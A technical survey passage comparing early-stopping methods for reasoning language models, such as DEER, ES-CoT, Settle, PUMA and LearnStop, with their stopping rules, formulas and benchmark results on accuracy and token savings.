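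Dynasor checks at regular token intervals instead of at sentence boundaries. According to *TERMINATOR* (2026), the software stops the model once its answers agree over at least *w* checks. The agreement within the window is the share of the last *w* answers that equal the newest one:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=0}^{w-1} \mathbb{1}[a_{i-j} = a_i]$$

The software stops the model when $c_i$ reaches 1, meaning *w* identical answers in a row. Min and colleagues take *w* = 3 as Dynasor's setting. An operator could accept a lower value of $c_i$, such as four matches out of five, which would stop the model after the sequence 109, 109, 107, 109, 109. This would allow for the brief flips that Datta and colleagues found, about three per trace in mathematics, but it would also accept more answers that are still in doubt.

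Min and colleagues ran both rules on the same benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, with the reduction in tokens, checks included, in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | Answer Consistency | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0 | 35.1 (82%) | 45.9 (37%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3 | 21.9 (84%) | 58.3 (5% more tokens) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7 | 23.2 (91%) | 79.7 (3%) |

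Answer Consistency did as badly as in the original tests on hard problems. Dynasor kept much more of the accuracy on the two newer models, but its checks used nearly as much compute as it saved, or more. Neither result supports using a fixed count of identical answers as the only condition for stopping on hard questions.

### A sudden long run of one answer

A fixed count treats all traces alike, although a model that changes its mind every few lines differs from one that has wavered twice. Mao, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Early Stopping Chain-of-thoughts in Large Language Models*, compare each run of identical answers with the earlier runs in the same trace. Their method is called ES-CoT, and it works like this:

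1. At the end of each line, the software appends "The final answer is" to a copy of the trace and records the answer.
2. It groups consecutive identical answers into runs and notes their lengths $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$. The last run is still growing.
3. It computes the difference between each run and the one before it, $d_i = r_{i+1} - r_i$.
4. It stops the model if the latest difference is at least $d_{\min}$ and a t-test, a standard test for differences between averages, finds it significantly larger than the earlier ones.

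Mao and colleagues set $d_{\min}$ to 10 and the significance level to 0.05. Suppose the runs so far have lengths 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9. The differences between successive runs are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 6, so the model continues. If the last run grows to 13, its difference is 10, far above the others, and the software stops the model. In the ages problem, the runs at the seven checkpoints have lengths 2, 1, 1 and 3. The largest difference is 2, so the model would reason to the end. Checking after every line would give longer runs and might change this result.

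The software never stops a model that gives the same answer from the first line to the last, because there is only one run of identical answers and so no difference to test. With two runs there is a difference but nothing to compare it with. Answers that never change are common, as the multiple-choice results of Datta and colleagues show, and stopping early would be easiest on those questions. An operator would need a separate rule for them.

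ES-CoT reduced the number of tokens by about 41 percent on average. The table gives accuracy before and after, with the reduction in brackets.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63 → 60 (35%) | 73 → 50 (51%) | 40 → 37 (33%) |
| GPQA | 64 → 59 (48%) | 52 → 50 (41%) | 43 → 43 (30%) |
| MATH-500 | 60 → 62 (42%) | 68 → 62 (51%) | 59 → 57 (32%) |
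| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 19 → 26 (26%) | 25 → 25 (50%) | 16 → 17 (9%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 35 → 39 (46%) | 42 → 35 (57%) | 32 → 30 (38%) |

Mao and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, which is fair for the distilled Llama model. But Qwen3-8B lost 6 points on MATH-500, 7 on OlympiadBench and 23 on AIME, although the AIME loss is only seven problems out of thirty. Accuracy also doesn't reflect every changed answer. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B gained 4 points, but its answer differed from that of full reasoning on a quarter of the problems.

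The minimum difference controls the trade-off between accuracy and compute, while the significance level hardly affects it. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 34 percent with a minimum of 3, 45 percent with 10 and 50 percent with 20, against 52 percent with full reasoning. With a minimum of 20, it wrote 36 percent fewer tokens than with full reasoning. A minimum of 20 is probably a better starting point than the default of 10.

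Mao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the method. Let *p* be the probability that a provisional answer at the start of the latest run equals the final answer, and let *J* be the difference in length between the latest run and the one before. If only two answers are possible, the probability *e* of stopping on an answer other than the final one satisfies

$$e \le \frac{\rho^{J}}{1+\rho^{J}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

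With *p* = 0.6 and *J* = 10, ρ is 0.67 and the bound is 1.7 percent. With *p* = 0.4, ρ is 1.5 and the bound is 98 percent, so it guarantees almost nothing. A long run of the same answer is good evidence only if the model is already more likely than not to give its final answer, and early in a hard problem it may not be.

The proof also multiplies the probabilities of the individual answers as if they were independent, but each check reads the same text as the last one plus a few more lines. If a wrong assumption in line 3 leads to the answer 99, the checks after lines 4, 5 and 6 all include that assumption. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with taking a vote among separately sampled chains of thought, where the other chains can outvote one chain's mistake. Agreement within a single trace shows only that one line of reasoning has not changed its answer, so the true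 risk of stopping on a wrong answer can be much higher than the bound.

### Settle: training the model on its own settled answers

Settled answers are easy to find in finished traces and hard to recognise in unfinished ones, which makes them suitable as training labels. Brown and colleagues built Settle on this idea. They sampled 20 traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 50 mathematics problems and chose up to 40 points in each trace, at paragraph breaks and before phrases such as "Wait". At every point they forced an answer of at most 16 tokens. A point *j* gets the label

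$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T)$$

Here $a_T$ is the answer at the end of the trace, *K* is the number of checkpoints, and *E* is 1 if two answers are mathematically equivalent and 0 if not. The product is 1 only if the answers at checkpoint *j* and all later checkpoints are equivalent to $a_T$. In the ages problem, the checkpoints at 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens would be labeled "stop" and the four earlier ones "continue".

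The model then learns to adjust the probability that it gives to its end-of-thinking marker at these points, $p_j$. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \left[w\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\right] + \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The part in square brackets penalises a low probability of the marker where the model should stop and a high one where it should continue. With *w* = 0.10, missing a stop is penalised a tenth as much as stopping too soon. At a point where $p_j$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.07 if the label is "stop" and 0.69 if it is "continue". The last term measures how far the new model's predictions at all other positions have moved from the original's. Without it, the model produced repeated markers or no answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03 percent.

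A wrong answer that stays the same also gets the label "stop", because the labels come only from comparing the model's answers with one another. Writing the rest of the trace wastes tokens if it never corrects the error. Settled wrong answers made up 689 of the 40,000 labelled points. When Brown and colleagues based the labels on the correct answers instead, accuracy and length barely changed. However, 46 percent of the training traces hit the cap of 8,192 tokens, so some of the wrong answers that looked settled might have changed if the model had continued.

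On MATH-500, training cut the average response from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, the saving of about 40 percent already mentioned. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both accuracies include answers forced from responses that reached the cap of 16,384 tokens. A fixed limit giving a similar average length lowered the original model's accuracy by about 7 points more. Brown and colleagues then tested the trained model on other benchmarks without adjusting it.

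| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Settle | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 94.5 | 43% |
| AMC23 (school competition) | 93.4 | 90.8 | 36% |
| Minerva | 48.2 | 44.5 | 49% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6 | 70.4 | 36% |
| GPQA | 55.6 | 55.9 | 13% |

The savings carried over better than the accuracy. When Brown and colleagues chose *w* on harder problems to keep the accuracy loss within about a point, they set it to 0.025, and the saving on AMC23 fell to 8 percent. A saving of 40 percent therefore probably depends on problems that are fairly easy for the model.

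They also tested whether training should require the answer to last. They trained one version to stop wherever the current answer was correct and another to stop only where it was correct and stayed correct. Requiring the answer to last raised accuracy from 93.1 to 94.0 percent and used about 4 percent more tokens. Training also made the marker's probability a better predictor of whether a correct answer would last. Among correct provisional answers at the same token count, the original model's probability predicted no better than chance which ones would remain correct. With Settle, the probability ranked a lasting answer above one that did not last about 70 percent of the time.

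### A separate controller

Liu and Wang had earlier used the same labels to train a separate controller, leaving the model unchanged. The controller is a small recurrent network, an LSTM with 128 hidden units, that takes the model's final-layer activations after each sentence and estimates the probability that the answer has settled. Generation stops when the estimate passes a threshold tuned for each benchmark. With QwQ-32B, this cut token use by 44 percent on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On MATH-500, it cut token use by 32 percent and lowered accuracy by 5 points. Answer Consistency had lost 39 points on MATH-500, so the activations evidently contain information that a repeated answer does not.

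The controller more often stopped the model too late than too soon. Liu and Wang examined where it stopped on GPQA questions that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with full reasoning. In 64 percent of them, the model kept reasoning after reaching the correct answer, and in 18 percent it stopped on time. In 3 percent, the answer was correct but the shortened reasoning did not support it. In the remaining 15 percent or so, the correct answer was lost.

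Brown and colleagues trained such a controller on their own labels for Qwen3-4B. On MATH-500 it reached 90.5 percent accuracy with 4,038 tokens, while Settle reached 94.4 percent with 2,904, both without forced answers at the cap. With a threshold strict enough to bring its accuracy back to 93.4 percent, the controller saved almost no tokens. The gap is large, although the comparison somewhat favours Settle, because this controller learned from only 50 problems and read the activations every 128 tokens, whereas Liu and Wang trained theirs on problems from the benchmark itself. The controller is still useful to an operator who cannot change the model's weights, if the serving software gives access to the activations.

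### When answers are hard to compare

All these methods, including the labels for training, depend on deciding whether two answers are the same. For multiple-choice questions, this means comparing letters. In mathematics, 1/2, 0.5 and \frac{1}{2} are the same answer, but a plain text comparison would count two changes. Brown and colleagues first strip the formatting and then test whether the expressions are mathematically equal. If the program cannot parse an answer, it counts the pair as different, which delays stopping but is safer than stopping too early. For search queries, Datta and colleagues treat two queries as equal if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.9. This threshold is a judgement about which differences matter to the search engine.

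Poor answer matching can distort the measured accuracy as well as the point at which a run stops. Mao and colleagues report 60 percent accuracy for QwQ-32B with full reasoning on MATH-500, while Liu and Wang report 98 percent for the same model on 100 of those problems. The difference is too large to come from the choice of problems and probably reflects how the answers were extracted or matched. If ES-CoT compared its provisional answers in the same way, some of its runs may have ended because of a change in notation.

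Long answers are a bigger obstacle. For a programming task, each provisional answer is a whole program, so a check takes hundreds of tokens instead of five. Two programs that do the same thing rarely match word for word, so comparing them means running them on tests. When Min and colleagues applied Dynasor to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.0 percent, down from 51.8 percent with full reasoning, and generated three times as many tokens. Essays, proofs and plans are also long and hard to compare, and they have no tests to run.

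Better matching doesn't help when the answer settles on an error. In the ages problem, the two answers of 99 match perfectly, but both are wrong. Even when the short answer stays the same, the full response that a forced ending produces may be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next. An operator who has only provisional answers can require longer runs of matching answers and a minimum reasoning length, but both use more tokens.

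## One indicator to propose a stop, another to confirm it

A provisional answer is better evidence than a hesitation word, but requesting one after every sentence takes many tokens and gives an early guess many chances to repeat. Most recent methods therefore treat a hesitation word as a checkpoint and use a second measure to decide whether to stop there. A model that writes "Wait" has often just finished a step of reasoning, so this is a good point to ask for its answer if it has found one. The second measure is usually *confidence*, a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its provisional answer.

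### DEER

The best-known method of this kind is DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. It works like this:

1. The model reasons until it produces a word that marks a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm".
2. The software puts a short prompt in place of that word, asking for the final answer in a box, the usual notation for results on mathematics benchmarks. The model writes a provisional answer.
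3. The software takes the probability of the most likely token at each position of that answer and averages these probabilities.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software forces an ending and the model writes its response. If not, the software discards the provisional answer and the model resumes at the hesitation word.

For a provisional answer of *n* tokens, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_i(v)$$

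where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token *v* at position *i*. The threshold is 0.95, both in the researchers' published commands and in the replication by Nguyen and colleagues. Suppose the model in the ages problem answers 109 in three tokens. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, the confidence is 0.96 and the software stops the model. With 0.99, 0.97 and 0.74, it is 0.90 and the model continues.

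In one of the researchers' examples, a model had to express an infinite double sum in terms of two given constants, *p* and *q*. Its full reasoning ran to more than 5,000 tokens, including a supposed contradiction, before it answered *p* − *q*. DEER stopped the model at the first "Wait", which the full reasoning followed with "that seems too straightforward", and the model gave the same answer after 1,037 tokens.

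The researchers argue for checking each trace separately because the right stopping point varies widely. They cut traces from a 14-billion-parameter model at different points and forced an answer at each. For 37 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, some cut in the first half of the trace gave the correct answer. Of the problems the model solved with full reasoning, it still answered 61 percent correctly on MATH-500 and 35 percent on GPQA when cut off after a fifth of the reasoning steps.

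In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, Yang and colleagues reported traces 31 to 43 percent shorter and accuracy 1.7 to 5.7 points higher for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference covers 11 models on 10 benchmarks, with traces 19.1 to 80.1 percent shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher. The savings vary widely because the benchmarks cover different tasks. According to Papernotes' *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, a summary of the conference paper, the savings were 19 to 43 percent on mathematics and science and about 80 percent on programming.

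Other teams have mostly confirmed the savings but not the gains in accuracy. *When Is Thinking Enough?* and *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) both tested DEER on Qwen3-14B, which Yang and colleagues had also tested. The table gives accuracy with full reasoning and with DEER, with the token reduction in brackets. The figures for Yang and colleagues come from the Papernotes summary.

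| Benchmark | Yang and colleagues | *When Is Thinking Enough?* | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1 → 95.3 (59%) | 96.2 → 95.3 (46%) | 96.7 → 96.4 (53%) |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 → 94.0 (32%) | 95.4 → 94.4 (42%) | 95.3 → 94.8 (41%) |
| GPQA | 60.1 → 57.6 (61%) | 65.7 → 62.6 (5%) | 65.2 → 56.0 (55%) |

As with path deviation monitoring, part of DEER's reported gain probably comes from answering before the token cap, which was about 16,000 tokens. Hosseini and colleagues removed this advantage by making the model with full reasoning also give an answer when it reached the cap. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, DEER lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on all four of their models.

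Some of the original baselines were also low. In the April version, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.8 percent on GPQA with full reasoning, about the same as guessing among four options. Min and colleagues measured 49.0 percent for the same model, and DEER raised that to 51.5 percent. An operator should therefore expect DEER to save compute but lose a little accuracy, and to lose more on hard questions.

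*GLOBE* (October 2026) still uses this design. It requests a short answer when the model writes "Wait" or "Actually" and accepts the answer if its average top-token probability is high enough. The requests run in a separate branch, so the model keeps reasoning during the check. In one example, the model is choosing a tool to call and proposes a weather lookup at the first "Wait", but the software rejects it because the confidence is too low.

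### High confidence in wrong answers

DEER relies on the assumption that a model is confident in its answer only after it has reasoned enough. This assumption can fail when the average confidence hides doubt about part of the answer, or when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

To see how an average hides doubt, take an answer of ten tokens. The model is certain of nine and gives the tenth, perhaps a minus sign, a probability of 0.55. The average is 0.955, so DEER stops the model although its answer is close to a coin toss. The *geometric mean* multiplies the probabilities and takes the *n*-th root:

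$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_v p_i(v)\right)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean for the same answer is 0.942, which is below the threshold, so the model continues. But a doubtful token lowers the geometric mean less as the answer gets longer. With 20 tokens, 19 of them certain, the mean is 0.971, well above the threshold. A program of several hundred tokens can therefore pass with several doubtful lines.

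Yang and colleagues found the second problem in their own tests. According to GitHub's *DEER* (2025), a copy of their code repository, the Qwen3 models tended to be overconfident. For these models, they switched to the geometric mean and also required the model to write the end-of-thinking marker by itself after the provisional answer.

The added condition seems to matter more than the score. *When Is Thinking Enough?* tests the two separately on MATH-500. Stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and stopping whenever the model wrote the marker after its provisional answer gave higher accuracy. The marker condition may also explain the GPQA row in the table, since the rerun that saved only 5 percent of the tokens seems to have used it and the rerun that lost 9 points may not have.

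*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses only the marker, without a provisional answer. At each sentence boundary, it compares the probability of the marker with that of the most likely other token. It stops the model when the marker is at least 90 percent as likely as that token (a log ratio of at most 0.1). Averaged over six benchmarks, this cut the reasoning tokens of Qwen3-14B by 16 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.0 percent against 81.7 with full reasoning. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking it saved 27 percent of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.7 percent. DEER saved 22 percent on that model and scored 79.0. DEER lost accuracy mostly on the two AIME competitions, where it scored 14 and 16 points below full reasoning. Those DEER scores look like single runs on 30 problems, so a few problems would account for the gap.

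In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), which *When Is Thinking Enough?* cites, Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are overconfident, especially in their wrong answers, and become more so as the reasoning gets longer. Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tracked confidence from one "Wait" to the next. On average, confidence rose even in traces that ended in a wrong answer, and it distinguished right from wrong traces best in the early steps.

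A fixed threshold is therefore easier to pass late in a trace, and the longest traces are often on questions the model gets wrong. With Qwen3-4B on AIME, correct traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Stopping early lowers accuracy when the model is confident in a wrong answer it would later have corrected. The newer methods are designed to prevent this by replacing the confidence score, tracking it over time or requiring a second condition.

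### DTSR: the model rates its own reasoning

*When Is Thinking Enough?* introduces Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning (DTSR), which asks the model for a confidence score instead of using the probabilities. DTSR runs a check when one of six hesitation phrases appears and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. It copies the problem and the trace into a new prompt, which asks the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100, that the reasoning is enough to solve the problem. It stops the model only if the score is 100. On one programming task, the scores were 50, 90 and 100, and the response took 824 tokens instead of 10,596.

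The table gives accuracy averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks, with the token reduction in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | DTSR | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 | 81.0 (32%) | 79.3 (30%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4 | 84.8 (35%) | 83.0 (24%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 84.6 (29%) | 83.1 (23%) |

The new prompt presents the trace as somebody else's text. When the researchers put the same request into the running trace instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only four problems, from 95.0 to 94.2 percent, but the average length rose by 45 percent, from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. They conclude that a model judges reasoning better when it is presented as someone else's.

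The scores do not work as probabilities. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply at lower thresholds, so a score of 90 is a poor reason to stop. In effect, the score is a yes-or-no test that only the highest values pass. The researchers also chose the threshold on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks in the table, and tested only Qwen3 models, so other models or benchmarks may need a different threshold.

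DTSR doesn't need a short answer that software can extract, which helps with code. On LiveCodeBench it more than halved output length with little loss of accuracy. The evidence for open-ended questions is a single example about what would happen if gravity halved, which the model answered similarly with and without early stopping.

### CoDE-Stop: confidence over time

DEER never stops a model whose confidence stays low, so it lets the longest and least successful traces run. Hosseini and colleagues kept the confidence score and added a way to stop unproductive traces. Their method, CoDE-Stop, prompts the model for a provisional answer at every "Wait" and stops it when either of two conditions is met.

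The first is a confidence threshold that rises as the model reasons, because confidence is less reliable later in the reasoning. With the published settings, the threshold is 0.925 at the first check and 0.95 from the second check on, so it is almost the same as DEER's.

The second is a degeneration score, which adds up signs of instability:

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i v_i, \qquad v_i = \mathbb{1}\,(2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55), \qquad w_i = \log\frac{T_k}{T_i} + 1$$

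Here $c_i$ is the confidence at check *i* and $T_i$ is the check's position in the trace. The expression $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ is the confidence expected at the next check if the latest change continues. If confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the expression equals 0.50 and the check is counted as unstable. If confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the expression equals 0.70 and the check isn't counted as unstable.

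The weight $w_i$ makes early instability count more. Suppose the model is at token 8,000 and the software has found unstable checks at tokens 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Their weights are 3.08, 1.69 and 1, so the score is 5.77. The software stops the model when the score reaches a set limit.

The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, with the token reduction in brackets, checks included.

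| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4 | 77.4 (25%) | 76.9 (29%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 79.6 (38%) | 78.1 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0 | 64.2 (16%) | 63.3 (22%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2 | 72.0 (16%) | 71.3 (19%) |

CoDE-Stop saved 3 to 6 percentage points more compute than DEER but lost 0.5 to 1.5 points more accuracy, so these averages don't show a clear improvement. In a separate comparison at equal accuracy, it shortened incorrect traces more than DEER did. Like DEER, it has trouble with confident errors. With CoDE-Stop, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 65.2 to 54.2 percent, slightly lower than with DEER.

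Much of the degeneration score's value comes from length, since the score can only grow as a trace gets longer. When Hosseini and colleagues normalised the weights to remove this effect, the savings almost disappeared. Adding a limit of 40 reasoning steps to DEER also cut the incorrect traces, though less than the full score did. The researchers scale the score's threshold by the average trace length on each benchmark, so it has to be set for each kind of question. A service that receives mixed questions would have to guess each question's kind.

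### EntroCut: entropy after a trial ending

*EntroCut* (Yan, Liu and Wang, 2026) runs the check after the end-of-thinking marker instead of before it. When "Wait" appears, the software appends the marker and the words "So the final answer is" to a copy of the trace. It then measures the entropy of the next few tokens, the same measure of uncertainty that path deviation monitoring uses, and stops the model if the average is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.15 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.225 for a 7-billion one. If only two tokens were possible, these values would mean probabilities of about 96.5 and 94 percent for the likelier one, so the rule is about as strict as DEER's.

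After the stop, the model writes a full response and can finish solving the problem there. When Yan and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter model, a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, give its answer straight after the stop instead, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1 to 17.2 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 2 points. The larger model evidently does some of its reasoning in the response, like the distilled Llama model that solved grade-school problems there. Even when a confident provisional answer shows that the model is ready to answer, cutting the response short can still lose correct answers.

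| Benchmark | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 → 28.8 (46%) | 55.8 → 51.7 (24%) |
| AIME 2025 | 25.4 → 23.8 (47%) | 42.3 → 38.1 (32%) |
| AMC 2023 | 73.0 → 72.8 (31%) | 90.3 → 89.2 (18%) |
| MATH-500 | 83.1 → 81.6 (32%) | 92.1 → 91.1 (24%) |

EntroCut lost less accuracy than DEER in all eight tests, although the gap was only 0.4 points on AIME 2025 with the larger model. It usually saved less compute than DEER on the easier benchmarks. Yan and colleagues summarise the results in an efficiency ratio, the relative saving divided by the relative loss of accuracy. This ratio is unstable when the loss is close to zero. For example, the smaller model's ratio on AMC 2023 was 25.7 with a loss of 0.2 points, but would have been about 13 with a loss of 0.4.

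The entropy probe may add little on the larger model. On AIME 2025, stopping the reasoning at a fixed length gave 37.0 percent accuracy, against 38.1 percent for EntroCut with almost the same number of tokens. That difference is a third of a problem per run on a 30-problem competition. On the smaller model, the probe scored 23.8 percent against 21.9 percent for the fixed length, and used fewer tokens. The method has been tested only on these two small models and only on mathematics. It offers no new way to detect confident errors, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer also has low entropy.

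### PUMA: repeated reasoning

PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, uses repeated reasoning steps instead of hesitation words as the first sign that the model can stop. A model that restates earlier reasoning in new words has probably stopped making progress, whether or not it outputs "Wait".

A small separate model with 0.6 billion parameters converts each reasoning step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software flags a step if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.35 with the previous step's vector. Ordinary similarity models are not good enough because two steps can cover the same topic and still make progress, or use different words for the same check. Min and colleagues therefore trained theirs on examples of new and redundant steps.

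A flag only proposes a stop. The software requests a provisional answer at the flagged step and another at the next flagged step, and stops the model if all three of these conditions hold:

- The confidence in the first answer, computed with the geometric mean, is above 0.98.
- The two answers are the same.
- The confidence in the second answer is at most 0.03 lower than in the first.

If the first flagged step in the ages problem gave 109 with a confidence of 0.99, the second would have to give 109 with at least 0.96. To handle loops, a fallback rule stops the model after 50 steps if it produces several redundant steps in a row and its most confident answer so far scored above 0.8.

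The table gives accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, with the change in tokens in brackets, checks included.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0 | 57.9 (22% fewer) | 60.2 (36% fewer) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3 | 61.2 (31% more) | 64.7 (20% fewer) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7 | 81.3 (22% fewer) | 82.5 (28% fewer) |

PUMA saved an average of 26.2 percent across the five models tested. DEER's checks can use more tokens than they save, and on GPQA they made the Nemotron model generate four times as many tokens as full reasoning. This rarely happens with PUMA because it checks less often.

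The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024 weigh as much as the 500 of MATH-500. On AIME 2024, PUMA scored 3 to 10 points above full reasoning, a gain of one to three problems. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, it scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below full reasoning on all three models.

Min and colleagues also removed the parts of PUMA one at a time, using the distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

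| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 60.2 | 36% |
| Without the loop rule | 59.2 | 23% |
| Without the requirement that answers match | 57.3 | 38% |
| Without the redundancy check | 56.1 | 46% |
| Without the confidence threshold | 53.7 | 55% |

Removing the confidence threshold lowered accuracy the most, so confidence is useful evidence even though it is often too high. Removing the redundancy check more than tripled the number of provisional answers and lowered accuracy by 4 points. Each extra provisional answer gives the model another chance to be confident in a wrong answer, so a good first indicator protects accuracy as well as saving compute.

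PUMA's two ways of stopping affect different questions. When it stopped the model because both answers matched with high confidence, PUMA and full reasoning were both right in about 70 percent of cases. When the loop rule stopped the model, both were wrong in 53 to 68 percent of cases, so most of those stops lost no accuracy.

PUMA also worked on code, where provisional answers are long. On LiveCodeBench, it saved 18 to 19 percent and lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy after the researchers raised the similarity threshold to 0.50. They also used its stopping points to train the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, much as Settle uses settled answers. When trained with reinforcement learning, the model saved 35 percent on three benchmarks without any checks at run time, compared with 24 percent for PUMA itself, with about the same accuracy.

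## Weighing several indicators in one stopping rule

DEER and PUMA stop the model only when every indicator passes its test, so strong evidence from one can't make up for a near miss on another. PUMA lets the model continue when two provisional answers match but the confidence is 0.97, just short of its threshold. A trained classifier or a vote among existing stopping rules can instead weigh the indicators together and stop when the evidence as a whole is strong enough. Another approach still requires every test to pass but adjusts how strict one of them is as questions come in.

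### LearnStop

Dong and colleagues trained a classifier, LearnStop, that uses eight numerical features to decide whether to stop the model's reasoning. The software requests a provisional answer and computes the features at up to 14 checkpoints, the first before any reasoning and the last at token 12,288.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Budget | Logarithm of the tokens written so far; position of the checkpoint in the schedule |
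| Confidence | Average log-probability of the tokens in the provisional answer; their average entropy |
| Stability | Whether the newest answer matches the one before; how many times in a row the model has given it; its share of all provisional answers so far |
| Hesitation words | Density of words such as "wait" in the whole trace so far |

A logistic regression multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability that stopping is safe:

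$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i x_i\right)}}$$

Training sets the weights and the constant. A sum of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, and a sum of 3.0 gives 0.95. With a threshold of 0.93, the model would continue at 2.2 and stop at 3.0. The software stops the model at the first checkpoint where *P* exceeds the threshold and returns the provisional answer from that checkpoint. If *P* never exceeds the threshold, the model finishes its trace. In the results below, Dong and colleagues set the threshold so that stopping early should cause lost answers on at most 5 percent of all questions.

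The ages problem shows why the features must be used together. The table gives the stability features at four checkpoints in that problem, and the share includes the current answer.

| Reasoning tokens | 128 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 (wrong) | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Repeats the previous answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the run | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of answers so far | 100% | 20% | 33% | 43% |

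The wrong answer's run at token 128 is as long as the correct answer's run at token 768, and its share is much larger. A rule that used only these three features would likely stop there. The budget features can prevent this, because the classifier can learn from other questions that agreement after only 128 tokens is often a repeated guess.

Stopping at the first threshold crossing limits how well the rule can do. One mistakenly high score at any checkpoint ends the reasoning, even if the next checkpoint would have shown that the answer was still changing.

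### Training on "stopping loses nothing"

Dong and colleagues train the classifier on questions with known answers, 500 for most tasks, on which the model has reasoned to the end. Each checkpoint in these traces becomes a training example, labeled by whether the model could stop there without losing a correct final answer. This label differs from whether the provisional answer is correct only when the provisional and final answers are both wrong, since stopping then loses nothing.

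| Provisional answer | Answer after full reasoning | Label "answer is correct" | Label "stopping loses nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stop | Stop |
| Right | Wrong | Stop | Stop |
| Wrong | Right | Continue | Continue |
| Wrong | Wrong | Continue | Stop |

A classifier trained on correctness learns to let the model continue on questions that the model will get wrong anyway, which often have the longest traces. Settle's label also allows a stop on a wrong answer, but only once that answer has settled. LearnStop's label allows a stop even if the model is still moving from one wrong answer to another.

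Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, LearnStop saved 22.7 percent of the tokens with its own label and about 18 percent with the correctness label. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, the correctness label reduced the saving by 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points. The largest reduction, from 23.9 to 7.6 percent, was for the distilled Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. That model gets 40 percent of these questions wrong with full reasoning.

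The label matters surprisingly much for the Qwen3 models, which get only 3 to 8 percent of the mathematics problems wrong. Most of the lost saving was on problems that full reasoning solves. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, only 2.2 of the 9.7 points came from unsolved problems. The label probably affects solved problems because a long unsolved trace adds many more training examples than a short solved one. If all the examples from unsolved traces are labelled "continue", the classifier learns to predict "continue" at late checkpoints in general, including those of hard problems that the model does solve.

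The correctness label did better in three of the 15 combinations, two of them with distilled models on MATH-500. In one of those two, the Llama model saved 22.3 percent with the correctness label and 14.9 percent with LearnStop's label. An operator who already has the labelled traces can train both versions with almost no extra compute and compare them.

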